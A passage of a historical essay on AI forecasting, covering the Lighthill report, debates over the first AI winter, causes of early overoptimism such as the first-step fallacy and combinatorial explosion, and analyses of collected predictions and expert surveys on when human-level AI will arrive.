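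Michie made his best case for the bridge in the same *Nature* article as the poll. He wanted a theory of intelligence that would apply wherever intelligence occurs, as aerodynamics applies to both birds and aeroplanes. In a published review, McCarthy objected to Lighthill's categories. If people took them seriously, he wrote, most AI researchers would "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". Nils Nilsson and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers in protest.

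In 1973 BBC television also broadcast a debate on whether the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. His opponents could not point to a general-purpose robot, because Shakey was the best anyone had built.

Lighthill was right that the methods of 1972 ran into the combinatorial explosion. His advice to abandon the middle category looks much worse now, because the leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose programs that translate, write software and prove theorems, and they belong neither to factory automation nor to the study of the brain. But general-purpose robots remain far behind, and the wider aim took about half a century to produce results.

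### Did the report do what people say it did?

Historians often credit Lighthill with ending British support for AI in all but two universities, but they disagree about how independent he was. Haigh writes in his Communications of the ACM column that the Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar calls the Council's influence a milder "preliminary steer". He also found that Lighthill had argued throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so Lighthill may not have needed much persuading.

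Michie also had enemies at Edinburgh. Other departments, with heavy teaching loads, resented his group because it did mostly research and attracted so much publicity. In 1982 Lighthill told the Council that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh flourish, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". That year, in a review for the Council, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The government soon restored money for AI after another official report, named after its chairman, John Alvey.

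### Was there a first AI winter?

Funders cut AI research at different times and for different reasons. People usually describe the cuts as an AI winter from about 1974 to 1980, when funders punished the whole field because its founders had promised too much and failed.

| Cut | When | Main reasons historians give |
|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | From 1966 | Poor results and no need for the product |
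| US neural nets | After 1969 | A book by Minsky and Papert that proved limits on simple versions |
| British AI | From 1973 | Lighthill's report, and opposition to Michie's laboratory |
| ARPA's support for basic research | From about 1973 | Congress restricted the agency to work of direct military use |

Disappointment contributed to at least the first and third of these cuts. The translation cuts fit the usual story best, because the agencies had paid for a product that didn't work, but most of the promises they had relied on came from people other than Simon and Minsky. Minsky himself helped cause the second cut. Congress acted because it was worried, during the Vietnam War, about military power over university research, and its restriction would have affected ARPA's AI laboratories even if a computer had become world chess champion by the predicted date.

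Haigh also tested whether the field shrank, using the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group within the main American society for computing. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew roughly 19% a year before Lighthill's report and 23% a year after it. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

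Membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, since joining a society costs little. Haigh allows that the few laboratories that had relied on ARPA's large, informal grants may well have suffered while the wider field grew. He suspects that their members later shaped how the field remembered the decade, because they wrote the memoirs and gave the big lectures. But Nilsson, who worked at one of those laboratories, called roughly 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes" in a history that Muehlhauser quotes, and wrote that the promise of applications had sustained overall funding. The winter of the 1970s therefore seems to have been limited to some kinds of AI research.

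There is much more agreement about the winter that began in the late 1980s. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The slump that followed lasted about two decades, according to Haigh's next column in Communications of the ACM. This time companies had broken promises, but mostly about useful products rather than human-level AI.

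The founders lost very little. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Newell and Simon received theirs in 1975, eight years after the deadline for their predictions. No one else in AI won the award for another 19 years.

### A more careful way of talking

By the early 1970s, researchers were becoming wary of discussing human-level AI in public. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from human thought and asked experts when they expected particular products. In June 1972 ten men, including Michie, met at the Villa Serbelloni in Italy to discuss the threats that human-level AI might pose to humanity. They decided it was too early to speculate about the effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*,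 a history of the meeting, calls this claim disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding.

General predictions became rare. Muehlhauser reports that a search for published forecasts by individuals found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extended trends in computer power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. Muehlhauser found other forecasts that the search had missed, but he also found histories in which older researchers recalled learning to be careful.

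Some of them tried to pass the lesson on during the expert-systems boom. In 1982 Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* that when money was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". His account that scarce funding encouraged bold claims can be true along with the usual one, that bold claims made funding scarce. Two years later Minsky and others told the magazine that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical.

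The phrase "AI winter" comes from a panel discussion among senior researchers in 1984, near the height of the boom. Drew McDermott, the moderator, described a "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years, who worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He wanted to prevent an AI winter by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". The warning was accurate, but it didn't prevent the slump. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, part of a British argument about whether Lighthill had been right, cites a July 1990 *Wall Street Journal* headline about "Big Cutbacks" in the AI industry.

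## Why did able researchers expect so much so soon?

Many early AI forecasts rested on a mistake known by the 1980s as the "first-step fallacy". It consists of taking success on a simple version of a problem as a sign that the full problem is nearly solved. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, complained that the field had often succumbed to it. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, compares the fallacy to thinking that climbing a hill assures you of reaching the sky, and credits the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the critic of machine translation.

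### From the simple problem to the full one

Early researchers expected rapid progress partly because of how they worked. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, described the field as tackling one task after another, first with crude programs, then with better ones. Someone used to that routine would expect a program that plays poor chess to play good chess after a few more years. Danny Hillis, who later designed supercomputers, found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. He joined it a few years later and, in another passage that Muehlhauser quotes, recalled that by then "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

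Lighthill thought the most general cause of disappointment was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program looks for the right order to stack some blocks by trying every order. Five blocks can be stacked in 120 orders, ten in 3.6 million, and twenty in 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take 77,000 years to try at a million a second. A demonstration with five blocks would work perfectly without revealing that the method is impractical for twenty.

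In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated how many sequences of moves are possible in chess. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 900 possibilities, which he rounded to 1,000. Each further pair of moves multiplies the total by 1,000.

| Moves by each side | Positions | Time at 1 million a second | Time at Deep Blue's 200 million a second |
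|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁶ | 1 second | 0.005 seconds |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 10¹² | 12 days | 83 minutes |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years | 58 days |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ | 32,000 years | 160 years |

Shannon called a speed of a million positions a second "very optimistic". Richard Greenblatt's program of 1967 managed about ten, according to UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), so it would have needed more than a day to examine a million positions. A game of 40 moves by each side has 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that searching them all would take over 10⁹⁰ years, but his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that computers are now about a hundred million times faster than Shannon assumed, which would reduce the search time to about 10⁹⁸ years.

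But the founders must have known about the combinatorial explosion, since Shannon published these numbers in 1950. Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that even a parallel computer made from every particle in the galaxy could not search chess to the end. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), McCarthy complained that Lighthill treated the explosion as a recent discovery. He wrote that AI researchers had recognized it "from the beginning" and that a heuristic usually meant a device for reducing it.

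They overestimated what their rules of thumb could do. Suppose a rule reduces 30 moves to the three most promising. Looking three moves ahead for each side then takes only 729 positions instead of 729 million. But if the rule keeps the best move 95% of the time, the chance that it keeps the best move at every turn of a 40-move game is only about 13%. McCarthy reported that when chess programs went wrong, they had usually not examined the right line of play. He also admitted that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose rules of thumb for proving theorems.

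The first-step fallacy is also easier to identify afterwards than at the time, because some first steps do lead to further progress. Rosenblatt's simulated perceptron could only sort simple shapes, yet today's neural nets descend from the same idea. Dreyfus went too far when he wrote in 2012 that there was no reason to think anyone was making progress towards AI. That year a deep neural net won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Success on a simple problem is some evidence about the full problem, but very little evidence of how much work remains.

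### Chess as the core of intelligence

Many of the founders thought chess was a good place to look for the general principles of intelligence. In a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and Pamela McCorduck wrote that the young researchers believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The researchers thought they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else, then apply them to other things. Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted the obvious objection that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess.

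Shannon had a more modest version of this hope. He called chess a "wedge" for attacking similar problems, and listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including ones that could translate languages, orchestrate a melody and make logical deductions. He believed all eight were "possible developments in the immediate future". This is bolder than his other remarks from the 1950s, though he said only that the machines were possible.

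Claude Shannon thought chess was ideal to start with because its rules and goal are sharply defined and it is neither trivial nor too difficult. People also think it requires thought, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. But the sharp rules and separate moves also make chess a poor sample of the tasks that require intelligence. A manager drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has no list of allowed moves and no sharply defined goal.

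Programmers eventually succeeded at chess by exploiting these features. Shannon had expected a good program to consider only selected moves, as people do, and cited an experiment in which a chess master considered 44 positions before choosing a move. Most programs followed his advice until 1973, when David Slate and Larry Atkin gave up on their complicated selective program and went back to searching every move to a fixed depth. According to UC Irvine, the new program won that year's computer championship and other programmers began to switch to the same method.

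Searching every move was practical partly because of a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. If a program finds that its opponent could answer a move by winning the program's queen, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. At best, this reduces a trillion positions to about a million without changing the program's choice. Deep Blue could still examine some 36 billion positions in three minutes, about 800 million times as many as Shannon's chess master.

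Researchers learned little from this about problems with more choices. A player of the board game Go has about 250 legal moves, so three moves by each side give over 300,000 times as many possibilities as in chess. McCarthy later said, in a passage on the Chessprogramming wiki, that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". No program beat a top Go professional in an even match until 2016, when Google's AlphaGo did so after learning from examples and practice.

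In 1974 McCarthy still thought there was much more to learn from chess. He expected that a program would have to recognize "chess ideas" to reach master level. He had bet £250 that programs would play much better by 1978, and he lost. When a program earned a master's rating in 1983, it relied on special hardware for fast searching.

The founders' faith in chess can therefore explain why they expected a computer chess champion to be followed by machines that could do much else, but not why Simon and Newell thought ten years would be enough for chess itself.

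### Seeing and moving

The founders also misjudged which tasks would be difficult for machines. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He explained, in a passage Mitchell quotes, that evolution has had about a billion years to improve how animals sense and move through the world, while reasoning is recent, "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People see and walk effortlessly and don't notice how much work their brains are doing, so anyone who ranks tasks by how hard they feel will get the order nearly backwards.

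Lighthill reported in 1972 that computers took a long time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, even against a plain background. He also reported that engineers found it "repellingly formidable" to give a robot the hand-eye coordination that an octopus can learn. Yet most symbolic AI began with information that somebody had already put into symbols. Simon once said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognize your mother, but it was decades before programs could recognize a person.

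However, Simon's 1960 forecast already put problem solving ahead of seeing and moving, 28 years before Moravec described that order, and it was still wrong by decades about problem solving. The order can also change. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversation among the things that are hardest for machines, and four years later language models passed Turing's test.

### How much computing power was missing

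In 1961, Minsky said the IBM 704 might just possibly match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. The machine carried out about 40,000 instructions a second. The brain's speed is much harder to estimate. One method is to count synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. Commonly used estimates range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, depending on the assumptions made about the signals.

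Dividing the brain's figure by 40,000 and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the number of times computer speed would have to double. For 10¹⁵, the ratio is 25 billion, or about 34.5 doublings. The dates below are calculated from 1961, with one computer instruction counted as one brain operation.

| Brain's operations a second | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 18 months | Date if it doubles every two years |
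|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 27.9 | 2003 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁵ | 34.5 | 2013 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁷ | 41.2 | 2023 | 2043 |

A tenfold error in estimating the brain's computation changes the predicted date by only five to seven years, because computers improved exponentially. But the error could be much bigger. In a separate study of when human-level AI might arrive, Muehlhauser (2016) found that estimates of the brain's computation "differ by many orders of magnitude". Depending on the method, affordable computers had already matched the brain or might not do so until as late as 2087. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, which is the middle figure in the table.

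Even the earliest date in the table is 42 years after Minsky's remark, but he thought that good programs mattered more than raw speed. His calculation about the galaxy may have encouraged this view. It shows that no computer can search chess to the end, and he concluded that people could not expect better hardware alone to solve all their problems. That is true, but Deep Blue only had to look further ahead than Kasparov, not to the end of the game, and faster hardware helped it enormously in doing so.

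A shortage of computing power also made it hard to discover which programs were good. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. At one operation per instruction, an IBM 704 would have needed about 250 billion years. Nobody in 1961 could have tested whether a very large neural net would learn to use language, so Minsky could not have found out that the method he was dismissing would work.

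Still, hardware is only part of the explanation. Muehlhauser reported that most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle. For example, he said, computer hardware had probably matched the honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could look after itself outdoors as a bee does.

### Words and money

Mitchell argues that four fallacies keep producing overconfident forecasts:

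1. People treat success on a narrow task as progress along a continuum towards general intelligence.
2. They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines.
3. They describe programs with words for human abilities, then believe the words.
4. They think of intelligence as something entirely in the brain, which a machine could have without a body.

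She borrows a term for the fallacy about words from Drew McDermott, who in 1976 called labels such as "UNDERSTAND", used as the name of a program's main loop, "wishful mnemonics". He warned that a programmer who chooses such a name may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised him to call the loop "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something.

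The name of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver may have expressed their overconfidence without causing it. McCarthy wrote that the program's inventors had believed any problem-solving ability could be fitted into their scheme, and that this belief had "led to published predictions" about what computers would do and when. He added that they might have met their goals if they had been right about the scheme. On his account, they were wrong about how general their method was, and a duller name would not have corrected that mistake.

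The fallacy that intelligence doesn't need a body explains less of the early optimism. In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that a "physical symbol system", which is roughly a digital computer, has everything that general intelligence requires. Mitchell is right that most AI research has made a similar assumption. But today's language models handle language well without bodies, so the lack of a body can't be why the programs of the 1960s handled it so badly.

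Researchers also had a financial reason to sound confident. In 1982 Patrick Winston admitted that scarce funding had led to growing exaggeration, and added, "We're being whipsawed by our history." Such exaggeration is hard to stop once it starts, because a laboratory that honestly says a useful robot will take thirty years may lose the grant to a rival that promises one in ten. The optimistic Dartmouth proposal was itself a request for money. Even so, *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype* describes how its writer, who had known the proposal only for its "absurd optimism", was impressed on reading the rest of it.

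The need for funding doesn't explain the most famous predictions very well. Simon announced his at a banquet for operations researchers and was still defending them four decades later, when he had nothing to gain. Minsky offered to bet on his predictions, and his laboratory didn't have to compete formally for Pentagon money. The need for funding probably affected how much laboratories publicized their hopes more than it affected what the founders believed.

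### Was the whole field so optimistic?

These explanations assume that most able researchers expected too much, which may not be true. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications gave no date for human-level AI, so the famous forecasts may come from a vocal minority. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers expect it within twenty years, and half of them publish a date. The other 80 expect a longer wait, but only four of them say so in print. A historian who counts the published forecasts will find ten early dates and four late ones, and conclude that 71% of the field was optimistic when the true figure was 20%.

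Even Minsky sometimes declined to make forecasts. In the introduction to his 1961 survey, he wrote that intelligent problem-solving machines might well dominate the coming era, but that his purpose was "not to guess about what the future may bring". MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* quotes him as saying, "We do not like to predict how far artificial intelligence can be carried" with existing ideas. Lighthill wrote that the publicized predictions had gone further than most workers in the field expected, and that those workers were embarrassed when the predictions failed.

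This selection effect can make a field look more optimistic than it was, but it can't explain why Simon and Minsky were wrong, because they did publish dates. Their colleagues weren't all cautious either. In 2000 McCarthy wrote, on a page from the University of Toronto, that all the pioneers had aimed for human-level AI, though most of them realized the scientific problem was difficult. Lighthill also reported that people had entered the field in the 1950s "with high hopes". In 1972 he was still receiving letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought that a general-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill chose which letters to mention, but the scientists had written them privately, so what journals and newspapers chose to print can't explain their optimism.

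## How accurate have dated predictions of human-level AI been?

No machine could do the full range of human intellectual work by December 2026, so every prediction that human-level AI would arrive by then was wrong. But this is a poor test of forecasters in general, because a prediction for 2050 can't fail until 2050. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns in collections of predictions, including ones that can't be checked yet.

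### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of a machine with roughly human abilities. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected the predictions for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature from 1950 on. Armstrong and Sotala classified 62 as expert predictions, from people in AI, software and related fields, and 33 as non-expert, from journalists, writers and amateurs.

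Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance. If someone predicted only partial AI, or only superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to guess what some phrases meant. "Within thirty years" could be a range with a midpoint fifteen years away, or a deadline thirty years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing.

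The experts' predicted dates commonly differed by fifty years. The most common range was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). A cynical explanation is that forecasters prefer dates about twenty years away because they are near enough to make their work sound important but too far off for anyone to check during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster of expert predictions only "weak evidence" of this preference.

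They were more troubled that the experts' dates looked so much like everyone else's, which suggested that both groups were guessing in the same way. This similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds because the groups were small. The margin of error on the difference between 34% and 39% is about 20 percentage points, so a real difference could easily have been missed. Armstrong and Sotala also acknowledged that two groups can favour the same waiting times while one of them is more accurate.

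Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another cynical theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine formulated this in 2007 as the Maes–Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts instead compared forecasters' ages with how far away their predicted dates were. If the law held, the two would be strongly correlated, because a 30-year-old would name a date about fifty years away and a 70-year-old one about fifteen years away. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

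### Always twenty years away

Suppose people in 1960, 1980, 2000 and 2020 all predicted that human-level AI was twenty years away. The predicted date would have moved from 1980 to 2040, no closer after sixty years of research. If the forecasts had tracked the remaining distance, the predicted wait should have shrunk at some point. A constant wait is therefore a warning sign that the forecasts aren't based on the state of the research. Good's forecasts had this problem, since the wait he predicted grew slightly between 1959 and 1970.

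A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that human-level AI is twenty years away. Suppose she thinks it needs only one more idea, which has a 3.4% chance of being found in any year. That gives it a 50% chance of being found within twenty years, so in 1960 she says "twenty years". If nobody has found it by 1980, the chance per year is still 3.4%, and she should say "twenty years" again. There is a one in eight chance that the idea will stay undiscovered for sixty years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes more generally that some sensible forecasts look the same after time has passed. She should eventually wonder whether 3.4% was too high, though encouraging results might give her a reason to keep it.

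If forecasters keep predicting human-level AI in twenty years, that doesn't prove the latest forecast is wrong. If it arrives in 2040, the people who said "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 were wrong, and the person who said it in 2020 was right, though perhaps for no better reason. The pattern is a reason to give the latest forecast little weight, but not to conclude that human-level AI will arrive later, because a forecast that ignores the evidence can be too late as easily as too early.

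Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier forecasters whose predictions had failed. By 2012, fifteen predictions in their collection had failed, and the waiting times in those fifteen looked much like those in the whole collection. AI Impacts objected that failed predictions are not a fair sample of old ones, because predictions with short waiting times fail first. The table shows this for nine imaginary predictions, judged at the end of 2010.

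| Prediction made in | "10 years" | "20 years" | "30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Still open |
| 2000 | Failed | Still open | Still open |

In this example, forecasters' habits never change and a third of all predictions are for ten years, yet ten-year predictions make up half of the failures. If habits had stayed the same in the real collection, the failed predictions should also have covered shorter time spans than the rest. The similarity that Armstrong and Sotala found worrying is therefore a sign that habits changed, with later forecasters probably making fewer long-range predictions than earlier ones.

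AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 placed human-level AI a very similar number of years ahead, but most were made within twenty years of one another, so there had been little time for a change. But the six predictions from before 1980 all gave it less time than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance one time in 64, so the founders who published dates seem to have been more optimistic than later forecasters.

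### Who made the predictions?

Muehlhauser's more basic complaint was that too many of the collection's forecasters came from the same few circles. He used AI Impacts' version, which removed duplicates, survey results and predictions that one person had repeated within ten years, and added a few that the first search had missed. Of the resulting 65 predictions, five were made by the earliest AI scientists before 1971, 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who gathered on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

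Muehlhauser puts the number of remaining predictions at 29, but that would bring the total to 75 rather than 65. The right figure is almost certainly 19, which also fits his statement that the three groups made about 70% of the predictions (46 of 65 is 71%).

The eighteen futurists read each other's messages, so their predictions were not independent. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, but he asked them all much the same questions within two years. The search for predictions may also have been skewed. MIRI paid for it and had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the group of futurists. Muehlhauser suspected that people with other social connections would have found quite different predictions, and he declined to draw strong conclusions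 from any pattern in these.

He also found that the collectors had often worked without the original documents, and that later accounts of a prediction often differed from the original. Armstrong and Sotala's introduction runs this risk when it cites Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* as evidence that some people thought AI was imminent, because Minsky disowned the article's most famous quotation.

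The collection contains only a handful of predictions from the field's first quarter-century and only three from 1971 to 1992, so it can't show what most people expected in those decades or whether their expectations stayed the same. These gaps weaken the common claim that human-level AI has always been predicted to be about twenty years away. Müller and Bostrom repeated a version of that claim when they wrote that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" regardless of when one asks.

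### Asking researchers directly

Surveys avoid some of this bias because the people running them choose whom to ask. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from similar kinds of people and estimated that the survey dates were about a decade later, presumably because people with exciting forecasts are keener to announce them.

Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between Michie's in 1972 and one in 2005. In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop and polled the audience, which included the surviving participants and a group of graduate students. Asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of respondents said more than fifty years and 41% said never, according to results Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organizers.

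The larger surveys began in the 2010s. Müller and Bostrom ran theirs in 2012 and 2013. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported the surveys of 2022 and 2023, the second of which was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. The newest, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), draws on a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers.

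| Year of survey | People asked | Replies | What machines must do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Conference participants, Greek AI researchers, highly cited AI authors | 170 of 549 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 of 1,634 (21.5%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
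| 2022 | Authors at the same two | 738 (17%) | Every task, as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2026 | Standing panel | Not a one-off survey | Non-physical jobs, better than the top tenth of workers | 2050, if before 2100 |

Low response rates would matter most if people with strong views were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who led the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, defends her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team wrote to every author it could reach, paid people to take part, and said only that the 2023 survey was about the future of AI progress. A similar-sized survey by another group got replies from 4%. People who had studied in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer and tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

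The respondents' lack of preparation seems a bigger worry than bias. Only 7.6% of those in the 2023 survey said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so the others' answers were closer to first impressions, even though they were experts on AI.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their survey respondents in how many years human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They asked the others how likely it was to exist within certain numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50. Both versions measure the same beliefs, so the answers should agree, but the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. Grace and colleagues averaged over both versions.

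Another change of wording had an even larger effect. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task, or very soon after. Yet the 2023 forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

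Nobody knows exactly why the two questions got such different answers. People asked about tasks were told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, while people asked about occupations were not. The occupations group had also just answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other jobs, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular surgeon may make full automation seem much further off than the abstract phrase "every task" does. On either explanation, most researchers can't have had a settled date in mind before they were asked.

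The published date also depends on how researchers turn the answers into a single year. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. When Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers in another way, the date changed from 2061 to 2058. They also warned that fitting these curves means assuming human-level AI will certainly arrive eventually, so the curves can't represent the view that it never will.

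Compared with these effects, most differences between surveys are small. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it to take 74. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the expected date of human-level AI hardly moved, from 2061 to 2060, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 38. This is roughly what should happen to a forecast when events go as expected. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, and the expected date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier.

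OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the researchers were probably reacting to it and to the year's other advances. The 2023 survey covered more conferences and journals, but authors from the original two venues gave much the same answers as the rest, so the change of sample doesn't explain the shift. Among respondents asked to name years for given probabilities, Grace and colleagues found the shift far too large to be due to chance.

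The thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts is evidence against the idea that researchers always predict human-level AI the same number of years away. But it also casts doubt on the dates themselves, because if a year of news can move a forecast that far, either the 2022 forecast missed something important or the 2023 forecast overreacted. Forecasts can also move to later dates. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 49 of the 2016 respondents again about three years later, the group's combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this may have been chance.

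Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The panel survey of April and May 2026 is more recent and has a median of 2050, but it concerns a different event, which leaves out physical work and requires machines to outdo very good workers at no more than five times the cost. Its median therefore doesn't mean that experts have become more cautious since 2023. The panel also answered about six months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

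The 2050 date is also conditional. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. The panel's superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

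Other groups expect human-level AI much sooner. By 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was 2031. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who entered its survey about AI in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task. They chose to enter a contest about AI progress, so they are probably not typical of AI researchers.

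### Why long-range forecasts are hard to judge

Few of the 95 predictions came with a probability, and a single date is difficult to score even after it has passed. The forecaster may not have chosen the year, either. AI Impacts gives the example of a person who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000. AI Impacts would record 3000 as the date from which she thinks AI is more likely than not, although she might have said the same about 2100 if asked.

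Surveys ask for probabilities, but reports usually give the date by which respondents see a 50% chance of human-level AI. That forecast gets the same Brier penalty whether or not the AI arrives by then, so the other percentages are more useful for judging accuracy. Respondents in 2016 gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and those in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave it a 10% chance by 2022. It did not arrive by either date, so each forecast has a penalty of only 0.01.

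That score looks excellent, but it is hard to judge without a baseline. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning will have an average penalty of 0.21, and a good forecaster has to beat that. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so there is no such record to supply a baseline. Someone who had dismissed the idea and said 0% would have scored slightly better than the researchers so far, without necessarily knowing anything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

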